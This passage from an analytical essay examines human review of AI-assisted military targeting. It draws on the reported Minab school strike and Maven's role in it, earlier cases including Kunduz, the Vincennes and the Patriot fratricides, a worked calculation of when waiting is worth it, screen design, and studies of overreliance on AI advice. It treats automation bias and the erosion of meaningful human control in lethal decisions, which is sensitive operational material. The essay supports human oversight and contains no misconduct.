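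- **On 13 March,** Defence Secretary Hegseth announced a formal command investigation, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports.

More than 150 people died, but the exact number is uncertain. Al-Monitor (2026) reports Iranian state media's breakdown of 155 dead, including 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the local prosecutor put the toll at 156 and independent investigators put it at 157, including 123 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives a state media figure of 168 and notes that nobody has produced a final count.

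#### What officials have established

In the latest official findings, published on 17 September 2026, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to the mission, the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

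The Pentagon has published no findings of its own. Early in March, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reported that military investigators thought the United States was likely responsible but had not finished their work. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress on 19 May that the school was on "an active [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). He agreed to publish an unclassified version of the results. Even if Cooper is right about the base, a school does not become a military objective merely because it is on one.

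CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had held back part of the work. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes this as a failure to start the final phase of a full investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes an intelligence review and separately mentions an independent investigation that began in March and had included interviews with service members. If these were two separate inquiries, that could explain why other officials described the investigation as nearly complete.

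In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the elections. 72news.ru, a Russian regional site that draws on The Atlantic, reported in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) that officials had still not stated the cause of the strike as of 22 November.

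#### What remains allegation

The stale classification is the best-supported claim about the cause. Satellite images confirm that the site had changed, and Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, summarises press reports of preliminary findings that officers derived the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The account of the analyst's 2019 note comes from unnamed officials. The UN mission says the United States also acted on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, which it did not verify properly. Both accounts could be true, but waiting would be more likely to lose a commander, who might leave within the hour, than a naval headquarters, which would still be there the next day.

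AI's role is less certain. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. They also said that staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes, when it had once taken hours. The Straits Times attributes the finding that staff relied too much on Maven to a Bloomberg investigation, so the two newspapers are probably drawing on the same source. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

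Even on the officials' account, the mistake predated the war plan. Someone compiling the list by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong label. Working more slowly might have led that person to check a recent satellite image, or they might have continued to rely on the label. Outsiders cannot tell which without the Pentagon's report. The officials also said that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site after deep cuts to those teams, though it is unclear whether such a review would have caught the error.

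A check of the site's current use could have exposed it. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with a recent satellite image, checking the thousand targets of the war's first day would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. Some of those targets were mobile or secret, and clouds or camouflage would have hidden others. But planners could have started checking the fixed sites weeks earlier without losing the element of surprise.

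There may also have been time to prevent the second hit. YAC News quotes the UN mission describing only a brief interval between the two hits, while Fox News mentions reports of about 40 minutes. No public account establishes whether anyone looked at the site in between. If the interval was 40 minutes, the second missile may already have been in the air when the first landed, but recent Tomahawks can accept a new target or an abort order in flight.

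### What the four failures have in common

| Case | Time available | Who had contrary evidence | Why the attack went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Several hours | Image analysts and the drone crew | The crew played it down and the commander could not see the video |
| Kunduz | About a minute after the crew sent the coordinates | Headquarters at Bagram | Nobody matched the coordinates to the no-strike list |
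| Kabul | About eight hours, then two minutes after a child appeared | The strike staff, on their own video | They expected a bomber and missed the child |
| Minab | More than six years after the reported note | An intelligence analyst | The note was in an unconnected system |

In each case the contrary evidence already existed, although for Minab this claim relies partly on unnamed officials. Retrieving what one's own side already knows may therefore be the easiest check, since it requires no second drone and often takes less time than another look at the target.

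Confirmation bias most clearly affected the Kabul strike, and it probably also affected the Uruzgan and Kunduz strikes, where the crews already expected to see certain things. When observers have this bias, watching for longer can make a mistake worse because every ordinary stop or parcel adds to their suspicion. Staff can reduce this risk by writing down, before they start watching, what they would expect to see if the nomination were wrong. For example, an aid worker's car would stop at an office, pick up colleagues and return to a home with children.

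Broken communication did the most harm in Kunduz and Uruzgan, and stale data in Minab. Several people also relied on one feed, which can make a case look better supported than it is. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40 per cent chance of missing an error. If they work from separate evidence and make their mistakes independently, all three miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time. But all three will miss it if they depend on one drone crew's description and the crew has left out the children. Adding more reviewers with the same description would not help. Reviewers in Minab would have had the same problem if they all began from the same database label.

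### Strikes that people delayed or called off

Studying only failures gives a biased sample. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a strike that kills a family, while a strike that an officer cancels may leave only a line in a log. The four cases would look the same even if extra time prevented a hundred mistakes for each one it missed.

The best-documented cancelled strikes are those against Osama bin Laden, because the 9/11 Commission examined them. In December 1998, intelligence placed him in a residence in Kandahar. Senior officials decided against a missile strike because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing many civilians. A military planner told the commission that later intelligence suggested bin Laden had left before any missile would have arrived, but he still thought the United States should have taken the shot.

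In February 1999, officials held off attacking a hunting camp in the Afghan desert, partly because visitors from the United Arab Emirates might have been there. Bin Laden apparently moved on while they sought better information. Waiting may have spared the visitors, but it also lost a chance to strike him before he organised the killing of nearly 3,000 people. Nobody could have known that in 1999, but an account of waiting would be biased if it left out either such cases or the successes.

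Further observation can also change the method of attack. In February 2022, President Biden said he had chosen a ground raid over an air strike on the leader of Islamic State because there were families in the house. Soldiers got some of the residents out before the leader blew himself up. Rescue workers counted at least 13 dead, though an air strike might well have killed everyone in the building.

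Israel's military has published videos of pilots diverting or cancelling strikes when civilians appeared. The videos prove that late observation sometimes changes a decision, but not how often, because the military chose which ones to release. More recently, according to the Los Angeles Times, a person familiar with Maven said that functions added after Minab re-examine the intelligence behind a target and have already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many anomalies the functions caught, or whether catching them stopped any attacks.

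In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on homes in Afghanistan and stressed patience. The United Nations counted 359 civilian deaths from air attacks by international and Afghan government forces in 2009 and 171 in 2010. The drop is consistent with a benefit from restraint, but the order did more than lengthen observation, and the fighting also changed. The Uruzgan strike also happened while the order was in force.

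To measure the benefit of delay, a military would record every nomination that somebody delayed, what the delay revealed and what the target did afterwards. It could then compare these nominations with similar ones that nobody delayed. Without such records, the evidence supports waiting as a way to prevent some errors, but is not enough to estimate reliably how many.

### Calculating when to wait

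Before a check, the officer can compare what it might prevent with what the delay might cost. Waiting is worthwhile when

*p × c × H > D*

Here *p* is the chance that the nomination is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check prevents the mistaken attack, *H* is the harm avoided by preventing it, and *D* is the expected harm from delay. The estimate of *c* has to include every condition the check must meet to prevent the attack. If a second drone has an 80 per cent chance of revealing the error, a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time and an 85 per cent chance of changing the decision, *c* is about 60 per cent.

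These numbers are illustrative. The officer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the truck is harmless, and expects a mistaken attack to kill six people. If the truck is harmless, the check has a 60 per cent chance of preventing the attack. The check therefore avoids an expected 0.1 × 0.6 × 6 = 0.36 deaths.

Now suppose the truck really is a launcher:

| If she waits | Chance | Average deaths | Expected deaths |
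|---|---|---|---|
| It fires before the result comes back | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |
| It drives away and fires later | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| The check wrongly clears it, and it fires later | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | | **0.30** |

There is a 90 per cent chance that it is a launcher, so the expected number of deaths from waiting is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. That is less than 0.36, so she should wait for the drone.

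If the drone arrives and finds nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls to about 2.3 per cent. A second, equally strong check would prevent only about 0.08 deaths, while the same delay would lead to 0.29. On these figures, she should wait for the drone but not for another check, because each clean result makes it less likely that there is an error left to find.

If the check is another look at the same picture, *c* is close to zero and she accepts all the harm of the delay for almost no benefit. If a poor link to the person firing gives a warning only a 10 per cent chance of changing the decision, *c* falls from 60 to about 7 per cent, and the drone avoids only about 0.04 deaths. Repairing the link would do more good than sending the drone.

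The result depends heavily on guesses. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 8 per cent. If a mistake would kill 20 people instead of six, the threshold falls to about 2.4 per cent. Few officers can tell an 8 per cent chance of error from a 2 per cent chance, so the commander should prepare the estimates beforehand from test results and past strikes. Overconfidence is a particular danger. The staff in Kabul would presumably have entered a very small *p*, and the result would have favoured firing.

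Checks are much easier to justify for fixed sites. Delaying a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow usually does little harm, so even a modest chance of finding an error justifies the check. When a commander claims that delay would be harmful, as on the first day of an air war, planners can often do the check earlier.

### Duties that the calculation cannot override

If the attack would already be lawful, the sum can help the officer decide whether to make another check. An unlawful attack remains unlawful no matter how many lives it seems to save.

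The officer must still verify the target, whatever the calculation shows. Under Additional Protocol I, if doubt remains about whether a house or school is being used for military purposes, she must presume that it is not. The treaty sets no percentage for doubt, and states disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. But an officer who thinks a building is quite possibly a school may not multiply that possibility by the number of children and weigh the result against the launchers she hopes to destroy. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but since 2023 its law-of-war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

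The rule against excessive civilian harm also still applies, and it requires weighing that harm against military advantage rather than comparing deaths on each side. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, even if the earlier calculation favoured attacking.

The calculation has some bearing on what is feasible. If a check was available, quick and likely to work, a commander would struggle to argue afterwards that it was not practicable. The UN mission made this kind of finding on Minab, saying, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

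A lawful attack can still be a terrible mistake. Article 36 (2022) uses Uruzgan to challenge the assumption that civilian harm is acceptable, if regrettable, whenever an attack is lawful. Said found no breach of the law in Kabul either, although ten civilians died. A commander who asks only whether an attack is lawful may therefore skip a two-minute check that would have saved a family.

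## Designing the screen and the workflow for checking

The aircrew at Kunduz did not have the no-strike list that would have revealed their mistake. On the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in 1988, the evidence was on a console in front of the officer who needed it, but he did not check it.

### The *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft share. The airliner flew towards the ship. The *Vincennes* crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

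The official account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship first detected the aircraft just over seven minutes before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. He learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and had less than a minute left once the aircraft came within about ten miles.

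Two errors shaped what he heard. The operator of a device that interrogates aircraft transponders left it pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from there. The device picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed the code to Flight 655. A petty officer also reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer recorded a continuous climb.

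The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only on smaller read-outs at individual consoles. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had one of these read-outs, but he did not look at it before passing on the report that the aircraft was descending. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who had reported it.

Rogers asked for permission to fire at 20 miles, then held off until the aircraft was 10 miles away because the ship had detected no matching radar emissions from it. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, so the delay gained him nearly two minutes. The reports he received in that time made his picture of the aircraft less accurate.

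Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. A better screen might therefore not have saved the airliner. Both the investigating officer and Crowe nevertheless wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude information on the large screens. Crowe also wanted the captain to be able to separate crucial information from the rest without switching his attention between displays.

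### The Navy's experimental display

The shootdown led the Navy to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes tests in which experienced officers used the existing displays in simulated crises. The officers made mistakes much like those on the *Vincennes*. They mixed up the numbers that identify aircraft, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later.

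Part of the difficulty was the amount of data. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) estimates that an officer with full access to the data would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and judge its intent. Two or three are not enough. Officers generally see little threat in an aircraft above 20,000 feet and more in one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between, as Flight 655 did. At those heights, a single altitude reading is of little use, and it may be more useful to know whether the aircraft is climbing or descending.

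The programme's researchers built a prototype display from data that the ship already had. Its main parts were:

- **Track history.** A graph of the aircraft's height and distance over time, with the ranges at which it could hit the ship and the ship could hit it.
- **Basis for assessment.** A list of the evidence for and against the current assessment, together with the assumptions behind it. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, the officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon.
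- **Response manager.** A row of bars giving the earliest and latest moment at which each planned action would be useful.
- **Priority list.** A summary of all the aircraft and ships that needed attention, the most urgent first.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish a command display, which shows the user what to do, from a status display, which shows the reasons. An officer who sees only the word "engage" has to infer the reasons before she can tell whether the command is right. Officers who tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the designers let them call it up for any aircraft.

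Eight expert teams then tested the prototype. Each team worked through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, which made 32 runs. Morrison and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | With the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical aircraft and ships identified | Significantly more early and midway through a scenario, no difference late |
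| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warnings and radar illumination of threats | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Messages to clarify earlier ones | About a fifth of all messages, with no overall difference |
| Officers' rating of usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |
| Officers' rating of ease of use | 4.16 out of 5 |

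The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but its results section shows a reduction only for some topics, such as speed and altitude.

The first row matters most for decision time. The teams eventually found the critical contacts with either set of displays, but with the prototype they found more of them early, when they still had more possible responses. Changing the display can therefore add usable time without any change to the radar.

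The evidence on wrongful attacks is much weaker. The results do not include how often teams fired on a friendly or civilian aircraft. Officers rated the list of evidence for and against highly as a way to avoid such mistakes, particularly when they had time to read it, but this was their opinion. The experiment also tested the whole prototype at once, so nobody can say which part caused the results. Johnston, Paris and Smith's *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* describes a later experiment that would combine the display with training and track officers' eye movements to see which parts they used.

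One part used coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft matched the typical features of a threat. Officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

### What the officer needs on her screen

The officer who is reviewing the truck has more time than Rogers did, but she faces a similar problem. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed. One is time. Another is understanding the system well enough to know the provenance, quality and accuracy of its information and the reasons for its recommendations. Her screen should show at least the following:

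| Item | In the truck's case | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | The full video, including the yard next door | The software took pipes for launch tubes |
| Age and source of each fact | One analyst labelled the houses a launch site three weeks ago | The label is out of date or was a guess |
| Conflicting evidence | Two men are lifting the long object off by hand | The object is too light to be a launcher |
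| Known weaknesses | In tests, the software confused pipe carriers with launchers | A high score hides a familiar error |
| Time left | The last moments to request a drone or call the village | She starts a slow check too late |
| Changes since the last review | A bus has stopped beside the houses | The estimate of civilian harm no longer holds |

The Navy's bars are a better model for showing the time left than a single countdown. If the officer wants three of her 38 minutes to think about each answer, she must make the 25-minute call to the village by minute 10 and request the drone, which takes 15 minutes, by minute 20. When a countdown reads "28 minutes left", she seems to have plenty of time, but this is her last chance to call.

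A prominent timer can also do harm, as it did in the alien doctor experiment. The officer needs to know when each option closes, but she doesn't need a flashing clock while she watches the video. The screen should also show whether the attack will lapse or go ahead if she does nothing.

### Why a confidence score is not enough

The officer in the first example had a score of 91 per cent and a still picture. Whether that score means a 91 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher depends on where the developers tested the software.

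Suppose half of the trucks in their test pictures were launchers, and 91 per cent of those that scored 91 really were. In the officer's district, only one in twenty of the trucks the software examines is a launcher. If launchers and harmless trucks look the same there as they did in the test, then:

*odds of a launcher = (0.91 ÷ 0.09) × (1 ÷ 19) ≈ 0.53*

That is a chance of about 35 per cent, so the truck is probably harmless, even though the picture and the score are the same. Developers can correct for this if they know how common launchers are in the district, but in a war that figure may change from week to week.

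Even a well-adjusted score leaves out most of the table above. It may be based on a picture taken before the men began unloading. It could be 91 because all the evidence is fairly good, or because most of it is excellent and one fact contradicts the rest. In the second case the officer should look into the contradiction, but she can't tell from the number that there is one. The score also covers only the truck's identity, not the people in the houses.

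Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce the legal weighing of civilian harm to a calculation. Her examples include blast-radius calculations, casualty estimates and a cutoff for civilian casualties. Such numbers can inform the judgement, but an officer who sees "expected casualties: 2" beside "limit: 3" may feel that somebody has already made the judgement for her.

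### Waiting, deciding first and reading explanations

People may not use the information on the screen, even when it is good. Researchers have therefore tried to interrupt the habit of accepting the machine's answer, mostly in studies of members of the public doing everyday tasks.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for a high-carbohydrate ingredient. Some saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation straight away. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. These three designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with the explanations alone.

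Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a commander who picks a screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer may pick the one that helps them catch the fewest mistakes. On average, the designs also helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. If a commander introduces forced waiting, the reviewers who most need help may therefore gain the least from it.

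Park, Barber and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that people judge an algorithm's accuracy better when it responds slowly (*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*). A plausible reason is that people start working on the problem while they wait. If so, the officer must be able to see the video during the delay. If she saw only a progress bar, she would have nothing to think about and might spend the 30 seconds on another nomination.

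When the delay occurs also matters. Buçinca's participants waited before they saw the advice. ARI's proposed five seconds would begin after the software made its recommendation, when the officer may already have its answer in mind. It might do more good to show the officer the unlabelled video for five seconds before the red box appears.

Explanations have a mixed record. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both right and wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent paragraph about why the truck is a launcher could therefore lower the officer's catch rate, while links to the frames behind that identification might raise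 it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In their maze-solving experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze oneself. This suggests testing any explanation on the officer's screen by whether she can find a mistake faster with it than without it.

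Reducing overreliance can also lead people to reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer reasoning and estimation questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. They tested three ways of making people more careful, including adding a disclaimer and highlighting the uncertain parts. These reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. A trial of any such design therefore has to count the real launchers the officer rejects as well as the errors she catches.

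### One nomination, two workflows

The truck's nomination could reach the officer in two ways. The times are invented and leave out any wait for a drone or a phone call.

| Step | Approve or reject | Judge first, then compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The screen opens with a red box, the label "rocket launcher", a score and a proposed weapon | The screen opens with the video and a map, without a box, label or score |
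| 2 | The officer reads the label and looks inside the box | She writes down what the object is, who is nearby and how sure she is |
| 3 | She opens more evidence if she wants to | The system locks her answer, then shows its own with the evidence for and against |
| 4 | She approves or rejects | The screen marks the points on which they differ |
| 5 | – | She checks each difference that could change the decision |
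| 6 | – | She approves or rejects, and gives a reason if she has changed her mind |
| **Time** | **2 minutes** | **6 minutes** |

In the first workflow, the officer sees a long object inside a box labelled "rocket launcher", and pipes can easily look like launch tubes. In the second, she might write "flatbed, long objects, two men unloading by hand, fairly sure it is not a weapon" before the software's answer appears, with a note that it used a single frame from before the unloading began. She can then see how her description differs from the software's answer and ask the drone crew for a closer look at the load.

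The second workflow also leaves a better record. In the first, a correct approval looks the same whether the officer studied the video or pressed the button out of habit. The second lets her superiors compare her first answer, her final answer and what the truck turned out to be. If she often starts with the right answer and then switches to the software's wrong one, they know the problem is how she uses the advice, not how she reads the video.

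The workflow adds four minutes to each review. For the force that handled 80 nominations a day with two reviews each, that is 640 more minutes a day, slightly more than one reviewer's ten-hour shift. If a commander adopts the workflow without adding a reviewer, people will soon enter minimal descriptions in step 2, such as "vehicle", just to reach step 3.

The officer's first judgement isn't fully independent, either, because she knows she is sent a video of a truck only if it has already been flagged as a target. A second reviewer would help only a little, and only if neither sees the other's answer. If she and the software rely on the same poor picture, she still needs a separate source.

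Judging first can also cause errors if people have too little time to reconsider, as in the research by Cao and others. An officer who decides too quickly that the truck is harmless may stick to that view even when the software has detected a launch rail that she missed. The comparison in steps 4 and 5 therefore needs protected time as much as the first judgement does.

The second workflow seems better for attacks near civilians when there are minutes to spare, though the evidence for it comes from tasks involving meals and exam questions, not targeting. The crew of the *Vincennes* could not have followed all six steps, but they could have used a much shorter version, in which the air-defence officer reads the altitude from his own console before repeating anyone's report of it. Crowe similarly recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm or reject important reports, especially those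 that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire.

### Overload and ignored warnings

A designer who follows all this advice at once may overload the officer. Six vehicles with a dozen facts each make 72 facts, many of which keep changing. Hutchins and colleagues found that several contacts of this kind easily involve more information than people can hold in memory, and that complex systems meant to help had often added to the burden.

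The Navy's prototype offers some practical remedies. Its designers laid the panels side by side so that none could cover another. They replaced many numbers with graphs, and they showed how old an alert was instead of when it occurred, because officers cared about its age. Officers found the panels designed for a quick look easier to use than the ones that were mostly text.

The first view should show evidence that could reverse the decision, even if it takes the space of something the officer usually likes to see. Supporting detail can go behind a tab. But if the screen opens with the score and keeps the conflicting evidence behind a tab too, a hurried officer may never open it.

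The layout of a screen affects how people weigh the facts on it. People who receive facts one after another tend to give too much weight to the first, while people who see them all together may average them when they shouldn't, for example by letting three reassuring signs offset the presence of a child in the yard. The format also matters more when time is short. Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to read the state of a system from either digits or a polygon, then allowed them their usual time, half of it or a quarter of it. How well people coped depended on both the format and the uncertainty of the situation. A screen that works well in a relaxed demonstration therefore needs to be tested at the pace of a busy night.

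Warnings become less effective the more often people see them. A 2006 review of studies of computerised prescribing, by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, since the alerts often did not apply to the patient. The same would happen in targeting. If every nomination carries the warning "verify that civilians are not present" and 95 per cent of nominations are sound, reviewers learn that they can almost always dismiss it safely. Training may slow this habit, but the warning still would not help reviewers tell which nominations are unsound.

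A warning should therefore appear only when something specific is wrong, and it should describe the problem, such as "Nobody has checked this building's use since 2019." The officer should have to respond with information rather than tick a box. She might have to enter the date of the newest image and describe what it shows before she can approve an attack on the building. She could still type anything to get past the warning, so somebody has to read a sample of the entries. If this warning appears for half the targets on the list, the database should be updated, because no reviewer will read such a frequent warning carefully for long.

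## Training crews to question the system

Even a specific warning works only if the reviewer believes the system can be wrong. The US Army had trained its Patriot air-defence crews to trust their system. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, those crews twice shot down friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles, killing three airmen.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

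The crew of a Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they tracked a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on their screen was for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

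The crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than the "less than ten seconds" that ARI gives for this accident. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraq's particular weapons, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Waiting would also have put them in danger if the missile had been real.

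Better training might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had little to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that an ordinary descent met them, and the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators attributed the mistake to that fault and found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

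### The Hornet, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado accident, units put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". The fullest account of what followed is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped lead a review of the accidents. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot.

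On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The standby rule seemed to require a person's consent to fire, but the officer could give that consent without realising it.

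Central Command's summary does not mention a misunderstood order. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a battery and the command centre both mistook the Hornet for a missile, and that a second battery made the same mistake seconds later. Their reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. If the same interference misled both batteries, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first.

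The accounts also differ on blame. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, whereas Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What changed, and what did not

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more Iraqi missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

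The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. Hawley described it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as a step back from full automation. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 to the training and taught crews how to question the system's labels. But the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews kept making the same kind of mistakes when tests departed from the script.

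The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with the identification equipment and the links between air-defence units, and recommended giving operators more control. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If a system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have made about four such errors, nearly half the number of real missiles engaged.

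American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against real missiles. Trusting the system was therefore right in 82 per cent of engagements, but nobody stopped the other two. The share of false labels that crews caught is unknown because nobody has published how many they rejected.

*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes such accidents to how militaries buy and develop software. It also examines the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with a tanker, which the Navy first blamed on the crew. Later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Hawley's history of Patriot partly supports this explanation. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against a nuclear attack. The mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and training could not add controls that the designers had left out.

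### Has air defence made a small human role normal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that Patriot is part of a wider pattern. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined well-known failures. Bode (2021) summarises their conclusion that decades of developing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations. The danger is that governments may come to accept this reduced role as the standard for other weapons.

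American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term. Hawley believes, from experience, that officials were often satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console. Bode (2025) similarly warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that adding a person at the end of a process may create only the appearance of control.

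The main objection to training crews to question the system is that people are too slow to stop many missiles at once. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator who judges them one by one has three seconds for each. Hawley accepts that such an attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the system too little could also fail. Patriot's record also supports the objection. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did damage.

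This is a strong case for having an automatic mode and training crews to use it. It is a weaker case for leaving that mode on when most nearby aircraft are friendly and missiles arrive only occasionally, as in Iraq. It also doesn't justify giving people such a small role in an attack on a truck beside a row of houses.

### What training has to build

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) point out in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that operators who do not understand how a system works can manage until something unexpected happens. They also warn against rehearsing only the mistakes of 2003, because the next ones may look different. The officer reviewing the truck should therefore learn why the software confuses pipe carriers with launchers. If the software relies on the outline of the load, she can expect it to make the same mistake with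 scaffolding.

People lose skills when a machine does the work for them. The officer should regularly identify vehicles from raw video with the software off, while an instructor tells her what each one was and which clue she missed. Hawley and colleagues call this deliberate practice and distinguish it from running scenarios without close supervision, which they often saw in Army units. They cite estimates that complex work takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours to master. An officer who spends 18 months in a post works only about 3,000 hours, and few of them are practice. These estimates are too rough to set a legal minimum, but they show that frequent transfers can leave officers far short of mastery.

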